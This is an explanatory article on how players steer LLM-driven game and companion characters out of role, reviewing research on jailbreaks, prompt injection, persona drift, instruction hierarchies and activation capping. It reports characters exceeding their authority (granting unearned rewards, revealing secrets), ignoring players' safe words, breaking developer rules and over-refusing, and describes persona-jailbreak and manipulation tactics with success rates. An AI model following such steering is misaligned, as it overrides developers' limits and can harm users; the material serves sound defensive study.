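# How users steer language-model characters away from their intended behaviour, and whether it threatens the products

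## How a language-model character is built and what its designers control

A language-model character is a named persona in a game, an app or an advertising campaign, whose replies a large language model generates during the conversation. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. It writes a reply by predicting one token after another. Game studios use such characters as shopkeepers, quest givers and teammates. These are non-player characters (NPCs), meaning characters the software controls, which games had long before they used language models. Companion apps use language-model characters as friends, partners or confidants over many conversations.

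A traditional NPC speaks only lines written before release, and the player answers from a menu, so players can't talk it into anything else. When a language model generates the dialogue live, players can say what they like and get a fitting reply, but they can also steer the character away from its intended behaviour. Players have got Fortnite's Darth Vader to swear, and have persuaded characters in the martial-arts game *Where Winds Meet* to reward them for quests they never did. How far players can steer a character depends a good deal on how its developers built it.

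### One message, from the microphone to the gate

Joss is an invented example, a guard at a town gate with a quest to give and a secret to keep. The developer describes him in a system prompt, a text, normally hidden from the player, that tells the model who it is and what rules to follow. The part that gives his name, history, personality and manner of speech is the character card. A short prompt might run:

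> You are Joss, a guard at the north gate of Stonebridge, a walled town in a land of mud and swords. You are tired, dry and loyal to your captain. You know only the town and the road outside it. Wolves keep killing the mules. A traveller who brings you a wolf pelt earns a gate pass. Never reveal that the captain lets smugglers in through the mill drain. Keep your language fit for players of twelve and over. Never break character. The player carries a knife, a loaf and eight coins. Answer in two fields: speech (what Joss says) and give_pass (true or false).

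A prompt published in *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) contains the line "NEVER, under any circumstances, break character". The research set-up in *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a medieval nobleman character to hide his ties to a secret society.

A player walks up to the gate and says into her microphone that she has been two days on the road and wants to come in. Speech recognition turns this into text. What follows varies by product, and Inworld's *Character Interaction Node Demo*, a worked example from a company that sells tools for game characters, shows a fairly full version. There a safety check compares the player's text with a list of forbidden categories. If the text fails, the model never receives it and the character speaks a stock line instead. (The demo ships with the list empty, so everything passes.)

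Next the software assembles the prompt. In *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025) built merchants for a role-playing game. Their prompt combines the persona, the merchant's stock and prices, the place and time, the conversation so far, rules for trading and a description of the required answer format. The stock comes from the game state, the engine's record of facts such as what a player carries and which quests are done.

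The model retains nothing between messages, so the software supplies the history the character needs, and the developer or platform decides how much to include. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, clears a character's session after every round. PUBG Ally, a computer-controlled teammate that KRAFTON put into public beta in June 2026, keeps a profile of the player from match to match, its developers told NVIDIA. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for the companion app Chai, describes a cruder method in which the software always keeps the persona in the prompt but cuts away the creator's example conversation as the real one grows.

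The model now writes its answer. The speech field contains Joss's line, "Then you've met the wolves. Bring me a pelt and you'll have your pass." The give_pass field is set to false. Many products put an output filter here, software that checks a reply before the user sees or hears it. The filter may use a word list or a guard model, a separate model that classifies messages or replies as safe or unsafe. A synthetic voice then reads the line aloud, and the game code leaves the gate shut because give_pass is false.

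Fixed fields of this kind are called structured output, and the game uses them to turn conversation into events. Epic Games' *Create a Persona* suggests using them to lock part of a game behind a secret password or a riddle. The developer explains in ordinary English what each action is for, and the model uses that explanation to fill in the fields. A sample in Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output* even has the model report how many times the character has spoken to this player, though the engine could keep that count itself. In Kim and colleagues' system, by contrast, the model writes a placeholder for the price when the merchant first offers goods, and the game calculates the figure, which was correct 99.7% of the time. In PUBG Ally, the model requests an action, which is then executed by a behaviour tree, a conventional decision routine.

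*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 academic papers. Of these, 37 set the persona through the prompt and 33 used structured output, but only two had working guardrails at run time. The review leaves out industry reports, and only 20 of the papers concern characters that face players, so the guardrail figure describes research prototypes better than shipped games. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations*, for instance, mentions safety layers and filters on top of the model.

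### Why the role holds only loosely

The developer controls only the parts of this chain that surround the model. The model produces each reply by predicting what comes next in a single text, where the developer's rules are followed by the player's words. For example, Inworld prints a completed prompt for Harry Potter that begins with a profile of him, continues with the player's questions and his earlier answers, and ends just after his name, where the model adds his next line.

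The continuation that best fits the text is usually the one the developer wanted, since a description of a surly guard makes surly replies likely. But the player writes part of the text too. Suppose she writes a long, confident account of how the guard, Joss, took a pelt from her this morning and promised her a pass. A reply in which Joss waves her through then fits the text fairly well. The list of what she carries contradicts her, but it is just another line of text, and her story is longer and more recent.

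Programmers have largely fixed a comparable weakness in databases, SQL injection, by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that this fix doesn't work for language models because they have no such separation: inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it is quite possible that the problem will never be completely fixed, and advises developers to plan for their model sometimes being misled.

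Model makers label each stretch of text by its source and train their models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, which stops many crude attempts to steer a character away from its intended behaviour. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label to identify who is speaking. A system prompt therefore strongly influences the reply but doesn't reliably stop users from overriding it.

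### Role, content and authority

Joss has three limits that a player might get him to cross, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

A character's role is who he is and what he could know. A character who has never seen a printer steps outside his role if he explains how to unjam one, or if he says that he is a language model. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-playing models, sets the relevant boundary at the character's knowledge, since a model may produce the right answer when the character ought to have none. The exact boundary is partly a matter of taste. In Inworld's demo, the player asks Harry Potter for the sum of two and two, and he gives it with a nod to the wizarding world. Few developers would object to that, but more might object to a full page of algebra.

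Content is what the product lets any of its characters say. If Joss swears crudely at the player, he is fully in character and may be more convincing than before, but he has still broken the rules of a game for twelve-year-olds.

Authority covers what he may reveal and what he may grant. He oversteps it by mentioning the mill drain, or by setting give_pass to true for a player who has no pelt. Here too he can stay in role, because a tired guard might believably take pity on a traveller. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the game's design. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes a player who might have to reach a certain level and also convince a character of her worth before the city gates open. In that design, the player is meant to persuade the gatekeeper, but she can't talk her way past the level requirement if the game code checks it.

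The limits also differ in what enforces them. Safety training enforces the content limit by making the model refuse or redirect harmful requests whatever role it plays. This training does not depend on the developer's prompt, but it covers only what the model maker considers harmful, so mild swearing may get through. No model has been trained to keep the mill drain secret, so only two sentences in the prompt protect it. The developer can enforce the gate pass more firmly by having the code check the player's bag before it acts on the field. Usually only the prompt keeps the model in its role, and Mian and colleagues remark that developers often treat prompt templates as sufficient control even though these hold up poorly against hostile input.

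### Whose intentions make up the design

For most of these characters, the intended behaviour reflects what several parties wanted.

The model maker is the first to shape a character, through safety training. In April 2026 Epic's characters ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Epic's current help page refers to models that Epic hosts itself. Such a change can alter the safety training behind every character even when developers keep the same prompts.

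The platform also limits what developers can build. Epic forbids outside developers to create personas that give medical or mental-health guidance or play romantic partners, and it forbids attempts to bypass its safety systems. The platform may also want a character to drop its role in some situations. If a player talks about harming herself, Epic's characters direct her to professional help, whatever the character card says. An instruction never to break character would forbid this if followed literally, and here the platform's intention should clearly take precedence.

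In Fortnite's editor, the developer creates a character by filling in two fields, Personality and Knowledge, and writing any game code that reacts to the character's replies. If the character comes from an existing franchise, the franchise's owner also has a say. In *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026), Epic Games announced ready-made voices and personas for 36 Fortnite characters. Outside developers may use some of these but not edit them, and Epic lists 17 such locked characters. Actors agreed to the use of their performances for the voices. Epic learned that this consent matters commercially when the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge over the AI-voiced Darth Vader, as Palumbo recalls in *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations*.

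On some apps, users are also among a character's designers. Chai's characters come from creators who supply a name, a persona and an example conversation. *Character Design*, part of the manual for SillyTavern, a program in which people chat with characters they have made, advises users to put all the important facts in the description, because it always stays in the prompt. A user who pulls a character she wrote out of its role has changed her mind about her own story, which is hardly an attack. The limits she can break are those set by the model maker and the app, which still apply to her.

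### Jailbreak, prompt injection, role break, persona drift

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its maker or deployer meant to prevent. Because the definition depends on what they intended, the same input can be a jailbreak in one game and good play in another. Researchers usually report a jailbreak's effectiveness as its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test conversations in which the model shows the forbidden behaviour.

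In prompt injection, an attacker writes input that the model will treat as an instruction overriding the developer's own. A player who disguises her message as new orders from the game's developers is attempting prompt injection, whereas persuading Joss with flattery and a sad story is a different method, though it may get her the same gate pass. The injected text need not come from the person in the conversation. Mian and colleagues point to writing inside the game world as another possible source, and in a multiplayer game one player could tamper with a character that others meet later.

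Writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. NIST, the US standards institute, also bases its glossary entry *prompt injection* on the joining of the two texts. But the security group OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of injection, in a passage that FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025) reproduces, and Willison objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* when a NIST report did the same.

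The dispute has some practical importance for characters. A player who gets Joss to hand over the pass bypasses the developer's rules but not the model's safety training, whereas one who gets him to explain how to make a real poison bypasses the safety training. Willison's distinction is therefore close to the one between authority and content. The broader sense of "jailbreak" covers both cases, and players who say they have jailbroken an NPC rarely consider which they have done.

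A role break is a reply that does not fit the character's identity, knowledge or world. Research papers call it character hallucination. *Character-LLM* (2023), an early paper to use that term, applied it to characters who know too much for their era. *RoleBreak* (2024) widened it to any mismatch in facts, personality, values or world. In its example, an ancient Roman who is asked for a computer program starts coding when he should be baffled. A role break does not require an attacker. Joss may break role by helping a child who innocently asks for help with her homework.

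Persona drift is a change in a model's persona during a conversation, whether or not the user intends it. It can end in a role break, but it can also make Joss chatty, sentimental and no longer much of a guard over fifty replies that each look acceptable next to the one before. The model continues a text that includes the character's own earlier lines, and SillyTavern's manual warns prompt writers that a model picks up a lot from this history. Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character*, an older guide for developers, suggested starting the model's replies with a reminder of the role if it slipped in long conversations. Users' messages can also cause drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the helpful-assistant persona that chat models have by default, found that a model moved away from this persona after certain kinds of messages, including those that disclosed emotional vulnerability,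 which people write every day without intending an attack.

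## Single messages that pull a character out of its role

A single question can make a character break its role. *RoleBreak* attributes such failures to two causes, which it illustrates with a simulated Beethoven. Role training covers only a small part of what people ask, and the role and the question sometimes call for different answers.

### Gaps in training and conflicts with the question

Researchers had already tried to keep characters within their knowledge by training models on examples of refusal. A model trained this way to play Beethoven declined to write a sorting program in Python, saying that he knew music, not computing. But when asked about plate tectonics, it explained the theory as a textbook would, because its refusal examples included nothing on geology. It also wrote the sorting program when asked in Chinese, a language absent from those examples. The model had learned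 to refuse computing questions in English, but had not learned the general rule that Beethoven, who died in 1827, could not know about later discoveries.

Gaps can also concern the character's own life. When a user asks the Beethoven character whom he addressed as his "Immortal Beloved" in a famous letter, he lists the candidates, including Josephine Brunsvik and Antonie Brentano, as a biographer would, although the real Beethoven presumably knew who she was.

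Other questions conflict with the role outright. One user asks Beethoven what he thinks of electronic music and its influence on classical composition. The question presupposes an opinion he couldn't have, since he can't know what electronic music is, but the model supplies one and praises the new sounds. Another user asks about his recent collaboration with Mozart on a symphony, and Beethoven replies that there was no such collaboration. *RoleBreak* treats this as the more serious failure because the user wanted to write fan fiction and the character refused to join in, though the same reply would be right in a museum guide.

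### How often characters fail

The researchers took 50 characters from an existing test set and produced 1,013 questions by four methods. They asked about fields outside the character's own, translated questions into Chinese, probed gaps and disputed points in the biographies, and altered role descriptions with material from a similar character so that role and question clashed. They also anonymised the characters, because a model may have learned a lot about the famous ones. GPT-3.5 broke role in 48% of its replies, Claude 3 Haiku in 41% and the small open model Llama-3-8b in 59%. Two models built specially for role-play did hardly better than Llama, at 57% and 58%. RoleFact, a method that balances a model's learned knowledge against retrieved facts, lowered Llama's rate to 40%.

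These models are all old now, and the researchers chose questions that were likely to cause trouble. Newer models still fail, however, and *CHARM* helps explain why. Its researchers wrote questions for 40 real and fictional characters from five regions. They first asked a character directly whether he knew of something, such as a modern concept. In a separate run, they asked a factual question on the same subject, with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. GPT-5.5 correctly denied the knowledge 86.9% of the time but declined the factual question only 45.2% of the time. The corresponding figures were 94.0% and 64.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 91.3% and 18.9% for the older GPT-4o.

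Gaps in training therefore seem to be only part of the explanation. The models can usually identify when a subject lies outside the character's knowledge, but when asked for a fact they tend to supply it anyway. The test format may exaggerate this, because it offers four tempting answers and a stiff "I cannot answer that question", whereas a character in free conversation could simply act puzzled. The gap between recognising the limit and respecting it was wider for characters from Spain and the English-speaking countries than for those from Korea and Indonesia. The researchers suspect that models are worse at holding back when they have more information about a character's world. If so, the famous characters that brands like to license may be among the hardest to keep within the limits of their knowledge. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) examines skill instead of knowledge,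 testing whether a model performs no better than its role implies it should.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested a game villain whose instructions told him to stay menacing and in character, but also to respect a player's safety signals, such as a safe word. One language model played difficult but plausible users in eight-exchange conversations with another model in the villain's role. Software steered the search towards kinds of user behaviour it had not yet tried and scenarios that had already caused failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations, mostly when players tried to use out-of-game controls or step outside the story. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B, tended to make the opposite mistake, carrying on after the player's safety signal in 58% and 62% of conversations.

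Because the search looks for failures, these percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary players would see them. It is more informative that the two villains failed in opposite directions. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a rule in the prompt is weakest where it conflicts with the model's default behaviour from training. Claude's caution made it a poor villain. Helpfulness causes similar failures in other roles. When Qwen played a tutor with orders never to give complete solutions, it clearly broke that rule in 83.6% of conversations. Across the roles, the first violation came on average between the second and fifth exchange. A developer choosing between the two villains should probably prefer the one who breaks character too readily, since spoiling a scene does less harm than ignoring a safe word.

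Deliberate pressure also works, although the evidence on which kind works best is limited. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) tested six strategies against a health assistant, a customer-support agent and a financial adviser, and found that challenges to authority and emotional manipulation worked best. However, the study used older models, and its scoring counts phrases such as "to be honest" as signs that a character has abandoned its role.

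### What refusal costs the story

Characters that answer too much can be trained to refuse more, but their refusals also need to sound in character. *RoleMRC* (2025), a data set for role-playing models, includes seed scripts for refusals, and most of them are variations on an apology that a direct answer is beyond the speaker's "knowledge and skills". Unless a later step rewrites these lines in the character's voice, a pirate and a duchess will refuse questions in the same businesslike language.

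*RoleBreak* goes further and argues that refusal risks disrupting the story. It compares Llama-3-8b with three versions that rely on refusal: Protect Training, DITTO and RoleFact. The comparison covers query fidelity, which is the share of replies that fit the question, and story coherence, which is scored out of five.

| Model and method | Role-break rate | Query fidelity | Story coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
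| Llama-3-8b | 0.59 | 0.77 | 3.45 |
| with Protect Training | 0.54 | 0.75 | 3.19 |
| with DITTO | 0.44 | 0.73 | 3.22 |
| with RoleFact | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.14 |
| with Narrator Mode | 0.41 | 0.79 | 3.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 4.13 |
| with RoleFact | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.36 |
| with Narrator Mode | 0.36 | 0.89 | 4.21 |

Query fidelity fell only slightly on Llama, though the paper calls the drop marked. With about a thousand questions, a drop from 0.77 to 0.76 or 0.75 could easily be due to chance, and even DITTO's drop to 0.73 is modest. Story coherence fell more, by 7 to 9 per cent, and with RoleFact GPT-3.5's score fell by nearly a fifth. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim about the story than for the claim that refusing characters stop responding to the question.

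The results depend on the judges. GPT-4 rated coherence, and GPT-3.5 helped judge whether replies suited the role, although it was also one of the models being tested. A judge from the same family might well favour GPT-3.5's prose over Claude's. That bias matters less when both versions run on Llama, so the Llama rows are better evidence. No human players rated these stories, and a player who enjoys a character's stubborn ignorance might score a refusal higher than GPT-4 did. *FURINA* (2025), a later test of role-play, also found a trade-off between how well models play a role and how reliably they avoid role breaks.

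### Narrator Mode

*RoleBreak* proposes a remedy called Narrator Mode, which builds a scene around an awkward question so that the character can answer it in role. The method works through prompts and needs no new training. First, the model expands a short character description into a fuller outline, with background, personality, habits and rules for how the character deals with the world. When the user asks something, the model writes a short piece of plot that covers where the user and the character are, what the character does and feels, and why the subject might come up. The character then replies within that scene. Finally, the model checks the reply against the outline and the plot, and tries again if it doesn't fit.

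In one example, a user asks a model playing the actress Zhang Ziyi for some PHP code. GPT-3.5 alone readily starts on the task. With RoleFact, it gives no code and tells the user to ask a professional. The character also gives no code in Narrator Mode, where she admits that she knows nothing about programming and proposes to approach the problem as she would interpret a film character.

On both models, Narrator Mode cut role breaks about as much as RoleFact did, and it raised story coherence while RoleFact lowered it. The researchers also tested Narrator Mode with one part removed at a time. Removing the outline hurt coherence and fidelity to the role, removing the plot mainly hurt how well responses fit the question, and removing the final check hurt every measure.

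More than a third of replies still fail, and some of the successes look generously judged. The paper counts one reply as a success even though the first Ming emperor, who died in 1398, remarks in it that the Organisation of African Unity was founded long after his reign, which he could not have known. In a reply that the paper does count as a failure, the economist Herbert Simon is asked about the muon neutrino, and the narrator's inventiveness leads him to discuss particle physics out of character. GPT-4 may also have favoured replies simply because they contained more narration. A voiced character would respond more slowly with this method, because the plot and the check add work to every reply.

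### Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's

Narrator Mode tries to reconcile the role with the question. Model makers have mostly taken the other route and trained models to put the developer first when the two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the rule that OpenAI uses. Instructions rank in the order system, developer, user, tool, where the system message comes from the model maker and tool messages contain material such as web pages. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the instructions at rank i allow. Then, going down the ranks:

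Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the developer of Joss, the gate guard, allows only clean language. If a player asks Joss to speak in rhyme, he should, because he can do that in clean language. If she asks him to swear, the model should ignore her request, because no reply can follow both instructions.

To train this behaviour, the OpenAI researchers wrote simple tasks in which a higher-ranking message sets a rule and a short program checks whether a reply obeys it. A second model, without safety guardrails, writes a message meant to make the model being trained break the rule, tests it, and revises it based on the result. Training rewards the first model for replies that pass the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so the model can't earn rewards by refusing everything.

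After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the developer over the user in 95% of conflicts, up from 83%. Its success rate against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for the style users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40. This loss matters more for a character than for a coding assistant, because style is most of what a character offers.

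OpenAI's largest models now do even better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's robustness on such tests at 99.99%. Older models did far worse in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), where the pass rates of models such as GPT-4o quickly approached zero as the number of rules in the system prompt rose from one to twenty. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the ranking of instructions brittle, but the evaluations it cites date from 2024 and 2025. A user who simply tells one of the strongest models to disregard its developer will now almost always fail, at least in OpenAI's tests.

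Most characters are less secure than one would expect from those figures. Games need quick, cheap replies, and Epic has used Flash-Lite, a light model from a company other than OpenAI. OpenAI also trained Astra against the same family of automated attacker that it used in the test. *IH-Challenge* includes only rules that a program can check, such as a ban on swearing or on revealing a PIN, and no short program can check whether a line sounds like a tired guard who has never left Stonebridge.

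Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish a task's goal from the constraints on how to carry it out. They report that the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no examples in which two goals conflict. Beethoven's sorting program looks like such a conflict, because the user gives the model a different job rather than asking for a ruder or less secretive composer. When Chen and colleagues added goal conflicts to the training of two small open models, the models ranked instructions better on a wide range of real tasks not seen in training.

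### Taking up the player's story without taking orders

No prompt covers everything, so even a model that ranked instructions perfectly would have to work out what the developer wanted. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. In one of its examples, a recipe app's assistant declines to report sports news, although the developer never mentioned sport. In another, a car-sales bot should refuse a demand to sell a car for a dollar. The document also warns against letting a user's message change the model's persona.

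These examples are easy because the developer wants nothing from the user except a request on the right subject. In a story, the developer wants the user to invent things. If a player tells Joss that it has started to rain, he should turn up his collar. If she tells him that the captain has just come round the corner, she may be adding a good scene or preparing to give him orders in the captain's name. Both lines come from the user and neither contradicts the prompt, so ranking instructions by source can't separate them. A model that treats every such line as an attempted override will be safe but very dull, while one that accepts them all lets the player decide things the developer meant to control, which can include when to reveal secrets and grant rewards.

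Tabletop games have long divided this authority between the players, who decide what their characters attempt, and a game master, who runs the story and applies the rules. *CriticaLLM* (2026) makes a language model the game master and requires it to adapt to the players' decisions, reject actions that break the rules, and keep anyone from dramatically changing the main plot.

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep to such a division. They turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories and had one language model narrate each story while another acted as a player who tried to rush the plot or revise what had already happened. A run ended when the narrator contradicted an established fact, broke a commitment of the plot or ignored what the player did. The narrator could block an action as long as it acknowledged the attempt and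 explained the outcome. That rule would be sensible for Joss too. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, got through 20 turns without such an error in 42% of the stories. Ma and colleagues attribute the errors partly to accommodation, meaning that models often give way when a player's claim contradicts the record.

Two narrators that kept to the story better also ignored the player more. GPT-5.2 contradicted established facts least often, in 40% of stories, but ignored the player most often, in 31%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system, it broke plot commitments in 4% of stories, down from 26%, but ignored the player's actions in 38%, up from 13%. They suspect that the memory's summaries left out details of what the player had done. The increase may also be partly because a narrator that avoids one error lasts longer and has more chances to make another.

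When the player cooperated, GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted about twice as long on average, but 81 of the 100 still ended in a conflict, most often because the narrator contradicted an established fact.

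## Changes in a character over a long conversation

Ma and colleagues' stories usually broke down even when the player cooperated, and a persona can also drift without a hostile player. Studies that give a model a character mostly find that the character fades back towards the model's default assistant. *The Assistant Axis*, which gave the model no character, found that the assistant drifts away from its default. These drifts go in opposite directions, so a remedy for one could make the other worse.

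### How a prompt loses its hold

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to sound joyful and one to reply in French. At each round the researchers replaced the latest user message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, though it had seen only that copy's messages.

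Li and colleagues suspected that the model drifted because it gave less attention to its system prompt as the conversation went on. When a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to one. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of the weight stayed almost level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. To raise this share, the researchers replaced a share π with πᵏ, where k lies between 0 and 1, and shrank the other weights so that the total was still one. With k = 0.5, a prompt that received 9% of the attention would receive 30%. This method made the model follow its prompt more closely, but the model did worse on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the prompt during the conversation had a similar benefit and drawback. Li and colleagues present the link between attention and drift as a hypothesis.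 The two occurred together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones also lose a character's traits over a conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four messages, judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, half of them the student's.

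Repeating the whole persona slowed the decline by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. The decline slowed by 87% when a separate model compared the student's initial and latest scores and wrote a short instruction about which behaviours to show more or less of. No method stopped the drift altogether. Repeating the persona only after the scores had fallen worked no better than repeating it on a fixed schedule.

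A game developer would probably see less than 87%, because the model that wrote the corrections saw the student's scores on the same questionnaire used to measure success. Some of the decline may also come from the conversation rather than the model, since a student who has already described her chaotic homework has less reason to keep displaying symptoms. Still, the decline occurred even though every model had the persona in its context throughout, so keeping a character card in the prompt doesn't guarantee a stable character.

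*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, through conversations of more than 100 rounds on seven models. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The characters faded in both, but faster when the user wanted practical help, and their answers came to resemble those of the same model with no character.

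The fading made the characters safer in one respect. At the start, they complied with more harmful requests than the plain model did, but this difference shrank as the conversation went on. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless requests. These 100-round conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. But the decline was gradual, so shorter conversations should show some of it.

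### Measuring distance from the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* locates the default assistant inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can treat as a point in space. The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they wrote five prompts and put the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge model picked out the answers that were properly in role, and the researchers averaged the activations behind them to get one point per role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

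Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average for all the roles.

A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in this direction. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant self. *The Assistant Axis* also used a standard statistical method to find the main way the roles differ, and this gave a similar direction in all three models. Evaluators and consultants were near one end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a comparable direction but treats it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the only correct line between assistant and character.

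The researchers then looked for drift in conversation. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users, and each held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default when helping with code and mostly did when helping with writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about the nature of AI.

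Coding may look stable partly because 15 turns is short for a coding job. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, mainly in their tone and how they presented themselves. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compacting the session's history to save space did not reliably restore the original persona. This finding is also relevant to companion apps, which have to shorten long histories too.

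In *The Assistant Axis*, the model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said. This fits poorly with the word "drift", which suggests a slow slide in which each reply moves a little further than the one before. The study turned each user message into numbers that represent its meaning, and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R²), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

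Each message depends on the conversation before it, a complication the paper partly acknowledges. Nearly all messages in a therapy-like conversation sound like therapy, so an accurate prediction may partly reflect the general subject rather than the individual message. Researchers could separate the two by putting the same message into conversations with different histories and comparing the replies.

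One of the paper's case studies shows how quickly a model can return to the assistant character. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it complied. Its position moved further from the assistant when the user asked about the broker's past, and back towards it when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough ordinary questions, Qwen refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

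This also helps to explain why the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study faded faster when they gave practical help. How-to questions draw a model towards the assistant character, whether or not the developer wants that. If a player keeps asking Joss the guard for recipes and directions, he may start to answer like a polite, well-organised assistant. Questions about his childhood may keep him in role for longer.

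### Persona jailbreaks and activation capping

Users can also deliberately move a model away from the assistant character by giving it a persona willing to answer a harmful question. *The Assistant Axis* tested 1,100 combinations of a malicious persona and a question, drawn from an existing collection that covers 44 kinds of harm. These produced harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model. Without the persona, the questions produced harmful replies in 0.5% to 4.5% of cases.

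None of the three models was a frontier model, and the test put the persona in the system prompt, which players of most games can't write to. Users of apps that let them create their own characters can come much closer to these conditions. The choice of persona also matters, not only its distance from the assistant. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

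To keep models near the assistant, the researchers devised activation capping, which puts a floor under a reply's position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h on that axis, and τ is the floor. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let v = (1, 0), so that the first number gives the position on the axis, and let τ = 5. If h = (2, 6), the position is 2, which is 3 below the floor. The minimum is then −3, and the formula adds 3 to the first number, which gives (5, 6). If h = (7, 6), the position is above the floor, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The second number stays the same in both cases, so in principle the method changes only the position on the axis.

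The researchers tried several floors and ranges of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best settings acted on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. In staged conversations, capping also led the models to encourage distressed users to seek human contact, which matters for the companion apps discussed later.

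A 60% cut is large, but over a quarter of attempts still succeed if two-thirds or more did before. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same jailbreaks and ability tests that they report, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so a studio could use it on an open model it runs itself, but not on one it rents through an ordinary interface.

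### What capping might do to a villain

The models in the drift tests had no system prompt, so they were supposed to behave like the default assistant, whereas Joss is supposed to play a different character. If his developer capped the model to stop players from drawing him into harmful behaviour, she might also make him turn into a helpful assistant faster. The change would be greater for a villain, whose intended behaviour is less like the assistant's.

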